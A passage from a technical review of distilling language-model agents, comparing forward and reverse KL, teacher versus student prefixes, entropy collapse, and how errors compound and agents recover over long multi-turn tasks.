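On the teacher's trajectories, the teacher favors left after half of the prefixes and right after the other half. Forward KL averages the teacher's probabilities over these prefixes and reverse KL averages their logarithms, but both give p = ½. On the student's own trajectories, a slight lean to the left produces more prefixes where the teacher also goes left, which strengthens the lean. With forward KL, p stops at 0.93, partly because the teacher still splits evenly on the first turn, while reverse KL pushes p almost to 1 because it heavily penalizes leaving the route.

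All four combinations instead give 0.2% if the student cannot remember its actions but can count turns, and so learns a separate probability for each turn. The teacher splits evenly on the first turn, so the student does too. On the second turn, the teacher picks one side after half of the student's prefixes and the other side after the rest, so the student splits evenly again, and the same happens on later turns. Minimizing the full reverse trajectory KL would still make this student commit to one side, because that objective also penalizes an early choice for the disagreement it causes later. The usual on-policy update leaves out that effect.

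### What a language agent can see

A student that sees its history can copy the teacher exactly by picking a side at random on the first turn and then repeating its previous action. Both KLs are then zero, and the student succeeds every time whichever KL it was trained with.

A language agent is much more like this student. After renaming the field in one file, it can see from its prefix which spelling it used. The two-route task therefore gives little reason to expect reverse KL to help the agent, unless the agent is too weak to use that information.

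In a long task, however, the transcript may outgrow the context window, and the program running the agent may then delete old turns or replace them with a summary. If the summary lists the finished files but not the spelling, the agent can't tell from its context which spelling it used. Suppose this happens after every 25 turns of a 100-turn task, and the agent picks a spelling at random each time. It would then use the same spelling throughout in only one task out of eight. A careful agent could avoid this by opening a finished file to check. An agent that always uses the same spelling wouldn't need to, so a mode-seeking student could have an advantage here.

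Committing to one route also has a disadvantage. If one spelling causes a conflict in some projects, an agent that always uses it will fail there and may have few chances to learn the other spelling from its own trajectories. *UOPD* (2026), a method for training multi-turn agents, applies forward KL to the teacher's corrections so that the student learns behaviors it rarely generates itself.

### Evidence from robots and games

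The case for mode-seeking imitation comes from robotics, where a student often cannot represent two routes at once. Ke and colleagues describe a driver who steers left or right around an obstacle. Their student draws its steering angle from a bell curve of fixed width, so under forward KL it averages the two directions and drives into the obstacle. A language model doesn't have this problem at a single step, because it can give two edits a probability of one half each and none to any action between them. The risk for a language model is that it switches between routes over several turns.

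Ke and colleagues' framework covers any *f-divergence*. An f-divergence divides the teacher's probability for each outcome by the student's, applies a convex function f with f(1) = 0 to that ratio, and averages the results over the student's outcomes. Both directions of KL, Jensen–Shannon divergence, total variation and squared Hellinger distance are all f-divergences. The framework extends GAIL, and the choice of f determines how the output of GAIL's second network becomes a training signal for the student.

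They first tested the idea on two tasks small enough to list every candidate policy and calculate its divergence exactly. In one, the teacher chose equally between two good actions and never took a third, bad one. The student could either always take the same good action or follow a mixed policy that took all three. Reverse KL selected the single good action over most of the range they tested, and forward KL selected the mixed policy. Jensen–Shannon fell between them, but by its formula it still selects the mixed policy whenever that policy takes the bad action less than half the time.

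The other task was a 3×3 grid with an undesirable center square, which the teacher passed sometimes on one side and sometimes on the other. Minimizing reverse KL produced a policy that took one of the two routes, while minimizing forward KL or Jensen–Shannon produced a policy that headed between them.

In both tasks, only the divergence changed, so it must have caused the difference. But the tasks were also designed to limit the student. In the first task, a policy that chose evenly between the two good actions would have matched the teacher under every divergence, but that policy was normally unavailable to the student.

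In a larger experiment by Ke and colleagues on six simulated control tasks, reverse KL performed about as well as Jensen–Shannon on three and better on the other three. This experiment does not test the same idea, because the teacher was a reinforcement-learning policy with only one mode. Training was also reliable only after they mixed in some of the task's true reward.

Ghasemipour and colleagues came closer to separating the effect of the divergence from the effect of the training states. They compared AIRL, which minimizes reverse KL, with their own method, FAIRL, which minimizes forward KL. Both methods match how often the teacher visits each state-action pair. The table shows average rewards for these two methods, behavior cloning, and DAgger on four simulated robots after training on 32 demonstrations, with each student taking its most probable action.

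| Method | HalfCheetah | Ant | Walker | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning (forward KL, teacher's states) | 872 | 147 | 726 | 2,253 |
| AIRL (reverse KL, states and actions) | 8,347 | 5,984 | 4,433 | 3,425 |
| FAIRL (forward KL, states and actions) | 8,302 | 6,365 | 4,807 | 3,428 |
| DAgger (forward KL, states from all rounds) | 8,418 | 6,978 | 4,874 | 3,460 |

FAIRL and behavior cloning use the same direction of KL, yet FAIRL scored far higher on every robot. The gap between FAIRL and AIRL was small by comparison, and Ghasemipour and colleagues report that either could beat the other with enough tuning. They conclude that most of the gain over behavior cloning came from matching the teacher's states. They could not determine whether mode-seeking helps, and say that testing this would require teachers with several modes.

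Later studies found a larger gap between the two directions, but training instability may explain it. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, trained more than 500,000 agents and found that FAIRL's reward performed much worse than the others. Let ℓ be the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's visit frequency to the student's for a given state-action pair. AIRL's reward is ℓ, while FAIRL's is −ℓe^ℓ. At ℓ = 5, AIRL's reward is 5 and FAIRL's is about −742. Limiting the size of the rewards helped FAIRL considerably, so Orsini and colleagues suspect its exponential term caused its poor performance.

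They also found that AIRL's reward worked best with demonstrations from trained programs, whereas the original GAIL reward, which corresponds to Jensen–Shannon, worked best with human demonstrations. If the main advantage of reverse KL were mode-seeking, AIRL's reward would more likely have worked best with human demonstrations, since people probably vary their approach more than programs do. This is weak evidence, because human demonstrations also differ from a program's in other ways.

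*On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Chirra, Teoh and colleagues, 2025) again found that FAIRL performed poorly. The researchers used a language model to search for a better reward function, and the best one they found outperformed the standard methods overall. This function always gives a reward between 0 and 1 and doesn't correspond to any valid f-divergence. In adversarial imitation learning, a stable training signal seems to matter at least as much as the choice of divergence.

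### When the routes come from different teachers

Developers can also train one student on several teachers, each with its own habits. In Di and colleagues' formulas for the arithmetic mean under forward KL and the normalized geometric mean under reverse KL, a complete response y to a given prompt has probability

$$\pi_F(y)=\sum_i w_i\,p_i(y),\qquad \pi_R(y)=\frac{\prod_i p_i(y)^{w_i}}{\sum_z\prod_i p_i(z)^{w_i}},$$

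where $p_i$ is teacher i's policy and $w_i$ is its share of the training on that prompt. The same formulas can apply with only one outside teacher. Di and colleagues suggest treating the initial student as a second teacher when training penalizes moving away from it.

Their main example has ten possible responses, one of them correct. An expert teacher with a weight of 0.9 gives the correct response a probability of 99%, and a second teacher with a weight of 0.1 gives every response 10%. The student gives the correct response 90.1% under forward KL and 98.0% under reverse KL. Forward KL does better when the expert's probability for the correct response is below about 76%, though at 60% the gap is only about one point (55% against 54%).

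If the second teacher is wrong rather than uninformed, forward KL still keeps the student's probability for the correct response at or above 89.1%, the expert's contribution. Reverse KL sets no such minimum. If the second teacher gives the correct response a probability of one in a million, the student still gives it 94%, but at one in 10²⁰ the student's probability drops to 38%.

Such a tiny probability can occur in practice because it applies to a complete response. A teacher that gives each token of a 100-token response a probability of 63% gives the whole response about one chance in 10²⁰. If the same teacher readily produces a wrong response, the small weight on the correct response may not be enough to protect it. In a long task, a teacher can therefore suppress a good trajectory without giving any single step an unusually low probability.

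Length can also change the student's first step for a different reason than in the earlier two-teacher example. In another of Di and colleagues' examples, the expert again has a weight of 0.9 and chooses between two tokens at each step. The expert chooses the correct first token 99% of the time and then gives one token a 99% probability at every later step. After the wrong first token, it chooses evenly at every later step. The second teacher always chooses evenly. The table shows how often the student chooses the correct first token.

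| Response length in tokens | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.1% | 98.4% |
| 40 | 94.1% | 84.5% |
| 68 | 94.1% | 48.7% |
| 200 | 94.1% | 0.02% |

Reverse KL raises the expert's probability for each complete response to the power 0.9, which increases small probabilities relative to large ones. The wrong first token leads to a huge number of equally improbable continuations, and their combined weight grows faster with length than that of the few likely continuations after the correct token. The student can therefore favor the wrong first token even though the correct response is still the most probable single response. As before, the usual on-policy update avoids this and would leave the correct first token's probability at 98.4% for any length.

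Using two teachers can reverse the result of the two-route task. Suppose one teacher always goes left and the other always goes right, apart from the same rare slips. The teachers have equal weight, and the student sees its full history. Under forward KL, the student still follows one route, because its target at each prefix gives more weight to the teacher more likely to have produced that prefix. After one left turn, it almost always continues left.

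Under reverse KL, the teachers' weights stay equal at every prefix. One teacher goes left with probability close to 1 and the other with probability close to 0, so the normalized geometric mean is exactly ½. The student therefore chooses at random on every turn and stays on one route for ten turns only 0.2% of the time, even though it conditions on all its earlier actions. The usual on-policy update doesn't prevent this, because the target at each turn is already ½. Assigning each prompt to a single teacher does prevent it, because both formulas then give that teacher's own policy.

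## A four-way experiment that separates the divergence from the states

Two papers from 2023 brought reverse KL and training on the student's own text to language models. *MiniLLM* (2023) used reverse KL instead of forward KL, because forward KL tends to be mass-covering, and trained on text generated by the student. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* introduced GKD (generalized knowledge distillation), which also trains on student text. *Rethinking Reverse KL as Adaptive Entropy Distillation* (2026) notes that GKD allows other divergences.

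*MiniLLM* reported less *exposure bias*, the extra error a model makes when it continues its own text instead of the teacher's. It changed both the divergence and the prefixes, so either change could have reduced the bias. *LLMR* (2024) measured exposure bias as the percentage by which forward KL rises when the prefixes come from the student instead of the teacher. By this measure, exposure bias was high for distillation with either forward or reverse KL.

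In May 2026, Zhao and colleagues trained the same student with all four combinations of prefix source and KL direction to separate the two choices.

### What each direction rewards

At a fixed prefix, with P for the teacher and Q for the student, Zhao and colleagues write the two gradients as

$$\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim P}\big[\nabla\log Q(a)\big],$$

$$\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim Q}\Big[\log\tfrac{P(a)}{Q(a)}\;\nabla\log Q(a)\Big].$$

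Forward KL is supervised learning with the teacher's probabilities as labels. Reverse KL has the form of reinforcement learning. The student samples an action and receives the reward log(P/Q), which is positive if the teacher gives the action more probability than the student does.

The formulas that Piskorz and colleagues derive show how hard each loss pushes on an action's *logit*, the score a network gives an action before converting scores to probabilities. The push is P − Q for forward KL and Q·(log(P/Q) + KL(Q‖P)) for reverse KL. For student A from the first section's example, the pushes are:

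| Action | Teacher | Student A | Reward log(P/Q) | Forward-KL push | Reverse-KL push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the neighboring handler | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | +0.28 |
| Run the user's example | 0.39 | 0.20 | +0.67 | +0.19 | +0.23 |
| Edit the backend | 0.01 | 0.20 | −3.00 | −0.19 | −0.51 |

Reverse KL pushes hardest against the bad edit. It also raises the logit of the first action, which already has the right probability, because its reward of 0 is higher than the student's average of −0.47.

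Reverse KL is much weaker than forward KL at teaching an action the student almost never takes. If the teacher gives an action a probability of 0.39 and the student gives it one in a million, the forward-KL push is 0.39 and the reverse-KL push is about 0.00001. Thinking Machines therefore starts with supervised fine-tuning, which adds new behaviors, and then uses reverse KL to choose among them.

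The forward-KL push on any action is never larger than 1, while the reverse-KL push has no limit. Piskorz and colleagues prove that, as a result, a small change in the prefixes changes the forward-KL gradient only a little but can change the reverse-KL gradient by any amount. They expected the source of the prefixes to matter more for reverse KL.

### Effect sizes at two training lengths

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B-Base, a 0.6-billion-parameter model, using teachers of 4 and 8 billion parameters from the same family. The loss covered at most the first 128 tokens of each response in one set of runs and at most the first 4,096 in the other. Every run used the same learning rate, computed the KL over the full vocabulary, and took 1,000 training steps with 32 responses to mathematics problems per step.

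The tests were GSM8K and three harder sets, MATH500, AMC23 and AIME24. Each student attempted every problem three or five times, with a limit of 8,192 tokens per response. The table shows the percentage of correct attempts, averaged over the four tests and both teachers.

| Prefixes and divergence | 128-token training | 4,096-token training |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's prefixes, forward KL | 30.7 | 31.7 |
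| Teacher's prefixes, reverse KL | 32.8 | 33.4 |
| Student's prefixes, forward KL | 29.2 | 35.8 |
| Student's prefixes, reverse KL | 34.5 | 36.5 |

The choice of divergence mattered more than the source of the prefixes in short training (128 tokens), but less in long training (4,096 tokens). Reverse KL added 3.68 points on average at 128 tokens and 1.21 at 4,096. Student prefixes added 0.06 points at 128 tokens and 3.55 at 4,096, an average of 1.80 over both lengths.

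The 0.06 is an average of two opposite effects. At 128 tokens, student prefixes raised accuracy by 1.7 points with reverse KL and lowered it by 1.6 with forward KL.

Small differences in these averages mean little. AIME24 makes up a quarter of each average but has only 30 problems, and one extra correct attempt moves a student's score on it by 0.67 points. The gain from student prefixes at 4,096 tokens is better supported. On the two largest tests, GSM8K and MATH500, student prefixes gave higher scores in all eight comparisons, by between 3 and 8 points.

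### Training length is not task length

Compounding error would produce this pattern. In the first 128 tokens, a student has little chance to leave the teacher's path, so it hardly matters whose prefixes it trains on. Over 4,096 tokens it can drift much further.

But the experiment varied how much of each response the loss covered, while the test problems stayed the same. Students trained on 128 tokens still wrote answers of several hundred to several thousand tokens, without training on the later part. The runs where the loss covered more of each response also had up to 32 times as many training tokens in the same number of steps, which could have widened the gap between a better and a worse source of prefixes. The results therefore fit the view that the source of the states matters more as sequences lengthen, but they don't measure how loss grows with H.

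Two other settings could have affected the comparison between divergences. All students were trained with the same learning rate, which may suit one direction of KL better than the other. They also all sampled their test answers at temperature 0.6, and a student that spreads its probability more widely might have done better at a lower temperature.

### Entropy collapse and responses that do not end

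With 4,096-token training, reverse KL drove the student's entropy close to zero, and the student's responses grew to the length limit. On MATH500, the reverse-KL students averaged 7,669 to 8,191 tokens out of a possible 8,192. Those trained on their own prefixes ran almost as long on GSM8K's school problems, yet got about 70% of them right, so they must often have written a correct answer and then failed to stop. Such responses pass a test that checks only the answer, but an agent with the same fault might never finish its first turn.

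Forward KL did not always prevent long responses. Two of the four forward-KL students averaged about 2,000 tokens on MATH500, and the other two averaged more than 6,000.

Low entropy also made repeated attempts less useful. At 4,096 tokens, reverse KL was more accurate per attempt than forward KL, but its chance of getting at least one of several attempts right was 1.4 points lower.

Zucchet and Linderman confirmed the cause of on-policy distillation's low entropy by varying the divergence and the source of the prefixes separately, using the same student and training problems. Changing the divergence affected the student's entropy two to three times as much as changing the source of the prefixes. Training on the student's own prefixes slightly raised entropy, so the low entropy comes from reverse KL.

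They also prove that forward KL leaves the student with more entropy than its teacher. Suppose training has reached a minimum, and multiply all the student's logits by a number slightly above 1, which makes it more confident. At a minimum, this small change cannot alter the loss to first order. That is only possible if the average logit is the same under the teacher's probabilities as under the student's, and it follows that

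$$\text{student's entropy}=\text{teacher's entropy}+\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q),$$

averaged over the training prefixes. A forward-KL student that cannot match its teacher is therefore more random than the teacher by exactly the KL that remains.

Zhao and colleagues tried two remedies for the collapse. One, *KL mixing*, adds the two divergences at each prefix with weights λ and 1 − λ. On the student's own prefixes, a mixture weighted toward forward KL kept most of reverse KL's accuracy and sometimes slightly exceeded it, while entropy and length stayed stable. Balanced mixtures and those weighted toward reverse KL still produced overlong responses.

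The other remedy still used pure reverse KL on student prefixes, but training started with short responses and lengthened them only while entropy stayed above a threshold. Average accuracy rose from 36.4% to 40.0% with the smaller teacher and from 36.6% to 40.2% with the larger one, and responses became about a third as long. The gain on MATH500 was about 14 points, more than twice the largest gap among the four combinations in 4,096-token training.

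Training partly broke down in the 4,096-token runs, so that comparison understates what reverse KL can achieve. The fall in its advantage from 3.68 to 1.21 points is therefore only weak evidence that the divergence matters less in longer sequences.

### The ranking after reinforcement learning

Developers often follow distillation with reinforcement learning. Zhao and colleagues trained each student for another 1,000 steps with GRPO, which samples a group of answers to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The reward was 1 for a correct answer. The table shows accuracy after this training, with the change in parentheses.

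| Prefixes and divergence in distillation | 128-token distillation | 4,096-token distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's prefixes, forward KL | 33.8 (+3.1) | 33.5 (+1.7) |
| Teacher's prefixes, reverse KL | 31.8 (−1.0) | 30.4 (−3.0) |
| Student's prefixes, forward KL | 32.2 (+3.1) | 34.6 (−1.2) |
| Student's prefixes, reverse KL | 33.4 (−1.1) | 29.7 (−6.8) |

Accuracy fell in every reverse-KL row. In the 4,096-token runs, reverse KL went from 1.2 points ahead to 4.0 points behind. This is probably because GRPO learns from differences between answers to the same problem, and a student with almost no entropy gives nearly the same answer each time.

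The lead from student prefixes also shrank, from 3.55 points to 0.2. Forward KL did not always succeed either. The forward-KL student trained on its own prefixes with the larger teacher fell from 35.5% to 30.8%, and its responses ran to the length limit on every test.

Piskorz and colleagues saw a similar reversal on arithmetic puzzles. Students distilled with reverse KL at a low learning rate improved quickly under reinforcement learning and then collapsed. Students distilled on the teacher's prefixes achieved the best final results, even though some started near 0%.

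### What student prefixes cost

Training on student prefixes requires the student to generate new text and the teacher to score it at every step. For 128-token runs with the smaller teacher, Zhao and colleagues estimate that this takes 84 trillion operations per step, compared with 23 trillion for teacher prefixes when the teacher's probabilities have been saved in advance. With equal compute, teacher prefixes could therefore match or beat student prefixes in these short runs.

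Most of the difference comes from the 53 trillion operations the teacher needs to score the student's text. If the teacher also has to score its own text at every step, the ratio falls from 3.6 to about 1.1. Saving the teacher's probabilities becomes hard for long responses, because a 4,096-token response takes about 1.2 gigabytes at the full-vocabulary rate given in *Fast and Effective On-policy Distillation from Reasoning Prefixes* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026).

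Thinking Machines, by contrast, reports a saving in compute. On-policy distillation raised its 8-billion-parameter student from 60% to 70% on AIME24 with between a ninth and a thirtieth of the compute that more supervised fine-tuning was estimated to need. The two results are compatible, since a method that uses more compute per step can need far fewer steps. However, the fine-tuning estimate is extrapolated from 400,000 training prompts to 2 million, and the on-policy run started from a student already trained on the first 400,000.

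### Studies that agree and disagree

Zhang and colleagues compared the same four combinations with a 1.7-billion-parameter student, training only on the first 256 tokens. On student prefixes, reverse KL was the best and most stable, and forward KL also gave clear gains. On fixed responses, reverse KL helped slightly, while forward KL often left the student worse than before training. Reverse KL also beat forward KL in Zhao and colleagues' short runs, but the prefixes had a much larger effect here. One possible reason is that the fixed responses came from a public dataset written by a third model, QwQ-32B, so neither the student nor its teacher, Qwen3-8B, would necessarily have written those prefixes.

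The four-way experiment by Piskorz and colleagues gave a different ranking. They distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama models into a 1-billion-parameter student on medical, scientific and arithmetic questions, with three random seeds and two learning rates. Forward KL reached 71–73% whichever prefixes and learning rate they used. Reverse KL ranged from 35% to 72%, depending mostly on the learning rate, and got worse when they stopped limiting the size of each gradient. The lower of their two learning rates was 20 times the one Zhao and colleagues used, so reverse KL may have done well in the earlier experiment partly because the learning rate was so low.

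The two experiments had similar results for student prefixes. In Piskorz and colleagues' main tasks, where teacher responses averaged 94 to 135 tokens, student prefixes did not consistently improve accuracy on the trained task. But they raised accuracy by 10 to 15% on harder puzzles, which had four numbers instead of three, under both directions of KL.

In another test, with mathematics answers averaging 622 tokens, reverse KL on student prefixes scored highest, at 59.0%, up from 53.1% before training. This is consistent with a growing benefit from student prefixes, but each condition was run only once, and the 59.0% comes from the checkpoint that scored best on the test itself.

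In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) found that, on student prefixes, forward KL scored higher than reverse KL on open-ended science questions at most checkpoints and kept more entropy throughout. A language model graded the answers against a list of criteria that the teacher could see and the student could not.

However, their reverse-KL training probably did not follow the reverse-KL gradient. It used an estimate called k3, which for a sampled token is r − 1 − log r, with r = P/Q. The average of k3 over the student's tokens is the reverse KL. But if the program samples a token and then differentiates k3 with that token held fixed, the average gradient is

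$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim Q}\big[(1-r)\,\nabla\log Q(a)\big]=-\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim P}\big[\nabla\log Q(a)\big],$$

which is the gradient of forward KL. The comparison was therefore between forward KL computed over the teacher's 256 most probable tokens and a noisier one-token estimate of nearly the same gradient. It says little about the direction of KL.

Zucchet and Linderman point out a similar mismatch in a self-distillation paper, which describes its loss as reverse KL but uses forward KL in its code.

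### From one response to many turns

These experiments, like the earlier ones with noisy teachers, all end after one response, so even a 4,096-token answer is only one turn. No action does lasting damage, since the student can correct an algebra mistake before its final answer.

Zhang and colleagues measured the reverse KL at each position in student responses of up to 16,384 tokens and found it concentrated in the early tokens, so disagreement does not simply build up, even within one response. They suggest that the student is worse at planning a solution than at carrying it out. Training on only the first 1,024 tokens raised AIME24 accuracy to 34.8% after 30 steps, compared with 40.0% for training on full responses and 16.0% for training on only the next 1,024 tokens.

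KL can be low later in a response even when the student has not recovered from an earlier mistake. In an example from Thinking Machines, a student treats a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic. The teacher's scores penalize the words that begin the wrong line of reasoning but not the wrong final answer, because that answer is predictable from what came before.

Zhang and colleagues compared full on-policy distillation with supervised fine-tuning at a similar compute budget, and student prefixes were also not clearly better for long responses there. With an 8-billion-parameter student, fine-tuning on complete teacher responses scored 91.3% on MATH500 and 41.7% on AIME24, while on-policy distillation scored 87.4% and 44.2%. On-policy distillation did better on general science questions outside the training topic, with 48.8% against 42.2%. The two methods used different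 teachers and divergences, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the prefixes, but it shows no sign of a large penalty for training on the teacher's text.

For an agent, disagreement may not be concentrated early in the same way. A failing test or an unexpected search result can force the agent to replan at turn 30, in a situation its earlier mistakes helped create.

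## Drift measured turn by turn in language agents

Three rates determine whether an agent's loss grows in proportion to task length or faster: how often it errs when it has made no mistakes so far, how often it errs after its own mistakes, and how often it recovers. A single score on long tasks combines these rates.

The student from the earlier example errs with probability 0.001 per turn, in a task that offers one point per turn. After an error, it earns nothing until it recovers, and its chance of recovering is the same on every turn. The table shows how many points it loses on average.

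| Chance of recovery per turn | 25 turns | 100 turns | 400 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.32 | 4.9 | 70.5 |
| 2% | 0.28 | 2.8 | 16.8 |
| 50% | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

Tasks in each column are four times as long as in the one before, so linear growth would multiply the loss by 4 and quadratic growth by 16. With a 2% chance of recovery per turn, the loss rises 10-fold and then 6-fold. Growth is close to quadratic while the task is shorter than the time an agent needs to recover (50 turns on average in this row) and approaches linear after that.

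Recovery also matters when only final success counts. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses an illustrative model in which a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up an error each turn, and an uncorrected error has a 5% chance of ruining the task each turn. Raising the chance of recovery from 0 to 25% per turn increases the share of runs that survive 100 turns from about 10% to about 60%. In both cases, the chance of failing on the next turn starts at zero and rises before levelling off, even though the chance of an error in a clean run stays at 3%.

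### Following a plan for many turns

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of earlier mistakes with a task that requires no planning. The prompt contains a dictionary that maps five-letter words to whole numbers between −99 and 99. On every turn the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total.

In the experiment, Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma3 models with 4 to 27 billion had to answer without reasoning first. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, the chance would fall below 50% only at turn 69. For it to fall that low by turn 15, constant accuracy would have to be about 95.5%, well below the model's first-turn accuracy.

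Accuracy per turn fell as the task went on. Either the longer context or the model's own mistakes in it could explain this. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, accuracy was still below its starting value, but this gap shrank in larger models and almost disappeared in those with over 200 billion parameters. Adding errors to the history lowered accuracy further, even in larger models, an effect Sinha and colleagues call *self-conditioning*. Because they inserted the errors themselves, this further drop can't be due to hard turns causing both the earlier mistakes and the later ones.

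Their explanation is that language models learn to produce likely continuations, and after a series of wrong answers, another wrong answer is likely. The student in Kääriäinen's example, which copies the previous label, is an extreme case of this. But no teacher trained these models for the task, so the experiment doesn't compare divergences.

Self-conditioning disappeared when Qwen3 models reasoned before answering in thinking mode. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning had trained these models to get answers right instead of continuing the text, and the program deleted the reasoning from earlier turns. Prompting a model to reason step by step did not remove self-conditioning, and asking it to check its earlier work gave mixed results. Keeping only the most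 recent turns in the context helped, but this works here because the model needs only the latest total.

Reasoning also let models do far more in one turn. Without it, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not reliably add more than six numbers at once. Among the reasoning models of 2025, GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, Claude Sonnet 4 could add 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120.

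To see whether self-conditioning matters outside this task, Sinha and colleagues read another group's notes on failed agent runs. They estimate that something similar occurred in 20% of failures on GAIA (questions that require research), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks described in text). These estimates are rough, since an agent may also repeat a mistake because it lacks a better approach.

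### Carrying an old mistake forward

Sinha and colleagues count a turn as correct if the model adds the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong. After one mistake, an agent can therefore be counted correct on every later turn while still giving the wrong total each time.

In a follow-up in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, process a ledger of 400 records. For each record, the model had to state how many it had processed so far, copy a code, add two numbers and report whether the code had appeared before. Over 20 runs, the record count was correct in all 8,000 steps. Serval then changed one answer in the model's history so that the count was 10 too high. In all 20 runs, the count was still 10 too high 16 to 20 steps later. Each new count was one more than the last, so the model made no new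 counting errors but did not correct the inserted one.

When a reminder of the true count came before each message, all 20 runs returned to the correct count, usually within one step. Tool output can correct an agent in a similar way, because a failing test or a fresh look at a file shows the true state of the project, whatever the agent wrote earlier. An agent that relies on its own notes doesn't get this correction.

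Serval also found an error rate that rose without any sign of self-conditioning. The chance of a first error in recognizing repeated codes rose from 0.2% per step before step 200 to 1.1% after it, but the model did not get worse at recognizing codes it had seen 5 or 40 steps earlier. The additional errors came from repeats of codes last seen 150 or 300 steps earlier, which could only occur late in the task, and from new codes that the model wrongly reported as repeats. A rising error rate therefore does not by itself show that earlier mistakes caused later ones.

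### How often agents recover

Agents in realistic environments show runs of unusual behavior. *Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) analyzed 22 models that attempted 108 tool-use tasks three times each. Lee called a tool "canonical" for a task if more than half of the successful runs used it. After a call to a non-canonical tool, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be non-canonical too. Lee controlled for the model and the task, so differences between models or tasks don't explain this increase. But an unusual tool is not necessarily a mistake, and an agent that takes a valid alternative route will make several unusual calls in a row.

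When the same model both succeeded and failed at the same task, Lee found no clear difference in tool choice between the successful and failed runs until 75% of the way through. Wang, Wen and colleagues had a language model annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents, and the median fault appeared 18% of the way through. In 72% of these runs, the transcript contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but in most of those runs no agent acted on it. Early faults are compatible with a late difference in tool choice, because an agent can form a wrong belief early and keep using the expected tools for a while.

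In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) measured recovery directly by following 1,403 errors in desktop and web tasks. Agents recovered from 54.8% of their errors on the desktop and 32.8% on the web. The median recovery took two steps on the desktop and three on the web. The rate also depended on the model, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovering from 45.6% of its errors on desktop tasks and the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 65.9%.

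Duan and colleagues' results suggest that an agent often fixes a mistake quickly or not at all, so losses grow differently than they would if the chance of recovery were the same on every turn. If 55% of the mistakes by the student in the first table last two turns and the rest last until the end of the task, the student loses 2.4 points over 100 turns and 35 over 400. That is about half of what it loses with no recovery, but the loss still grows about 14-fold when the task is four times as long.

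Partial recovery also did little to improve final success. Agents completed 60.0% of the tasks in which they recovered from every error, 18.0% of those in which they recovered from only some, and 20.6% of those in which they recovered from none. Task difficulty probably explains part of the gap, since agents recover and succeed more often on easier tasks.

### Do agents fail at a constant rate?

Researchers can also infer the failure rate from success on tasks of different lengths. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures length by the time a skilled human needs. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, showed that a constant chance of failure per human-minute fits METR's data well. Under this model, an agent with a half-life of one hour should succeed at half of one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks.

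In February 2026, Ord withdrew the hypothesis of a constant failure rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A more flexible model has a shape parameter k, which is 1 when the failure rate is constant, below 1 when it falls and above 1 when it rises. Estimates of k for AI agents were mostly around 0.6, so an agent that had survived the beginning of a task seemed less likely to fail later.

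A mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same pattern. Suppose an agent fails at a constant 1% per minute on half of its tasks and 10% per minute on the other half. The combined rate falls from 5.5% at the start to 1.5% after 30 minutes because the agent has by then failed almost all the hard tasks, even though the rate within each task stays constant. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that curves like METR's can never rule out a rate that rises within each task, however precisely METR measures them.

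Repeated attempts at the same task provide more information. Write the chance of success on task $i$, which takes a human $t$ minutes, as $e^{-Z_i(t/s)^k}$, where $Z_i$ is the task's difficulty and $s$ sets the time scale. If two attempts are independent, the chance that both succeed is

$$\left(e^{-Z_i(t/s)^k}\right)^2=e^{-2Z_i(t/s)^k}=e^{-Z_i\left(2^{1/k}t/s\right)^k}.$$

Succeeding twice at a task of length t is therefore as likely as succeeding once at a task of length $2^{1/k}t$. If the failure rate is constant (k = 1), succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding once at a two-hour task. If k = 2, it is as likely as succeeding once at an 85-minute task.

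Zhao applied this to METR's records and found no model with clear evidence of a falling rate. In the older of two data releases, the estimates for all five leading models pointed to a rising rate, even when Zhao compared only attempts from different batches. The results from the newer release were weaker. Three of the five leading models that Zhao could test this way showed a rising rate, but none of ten did when Zhao used only tasks METR had timed with human participants.

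A rising failure rate would make the chance of failure grow faster than task length. With k = 2, lengthening a task from 10 to 20 minutes would raise the chance of failure from 1% to about 4%. But k could also exceed 1 because tasks get harder for an AI agent faster than they get longer for a human. Zhao concludes that distinguishing these two explanations requires testing the same task at several lengths. The rates are measured per minute of human working time, so they don't translate directly into rates per turn.

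*Beyond pass@1* (2026) has a similar problem, because it groups tasks by length and each group contains different tasks. Across 23,392 attempts by ten models, average success fell from 76.3% on short tasks to 59.8% on medium ones. For most of the models, the drop was steeper than a constant error rate predicts, which *Beyond pass@1* attributes to agents persisting in their errors. But average success was 50.5% on long tasks and 52.1% on very long ones, so it stopped falling where compounding should have been strongest. The differences between tasks may explain both the steep drop and the plateau.

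### How far a cloned agent drifts from its teacher

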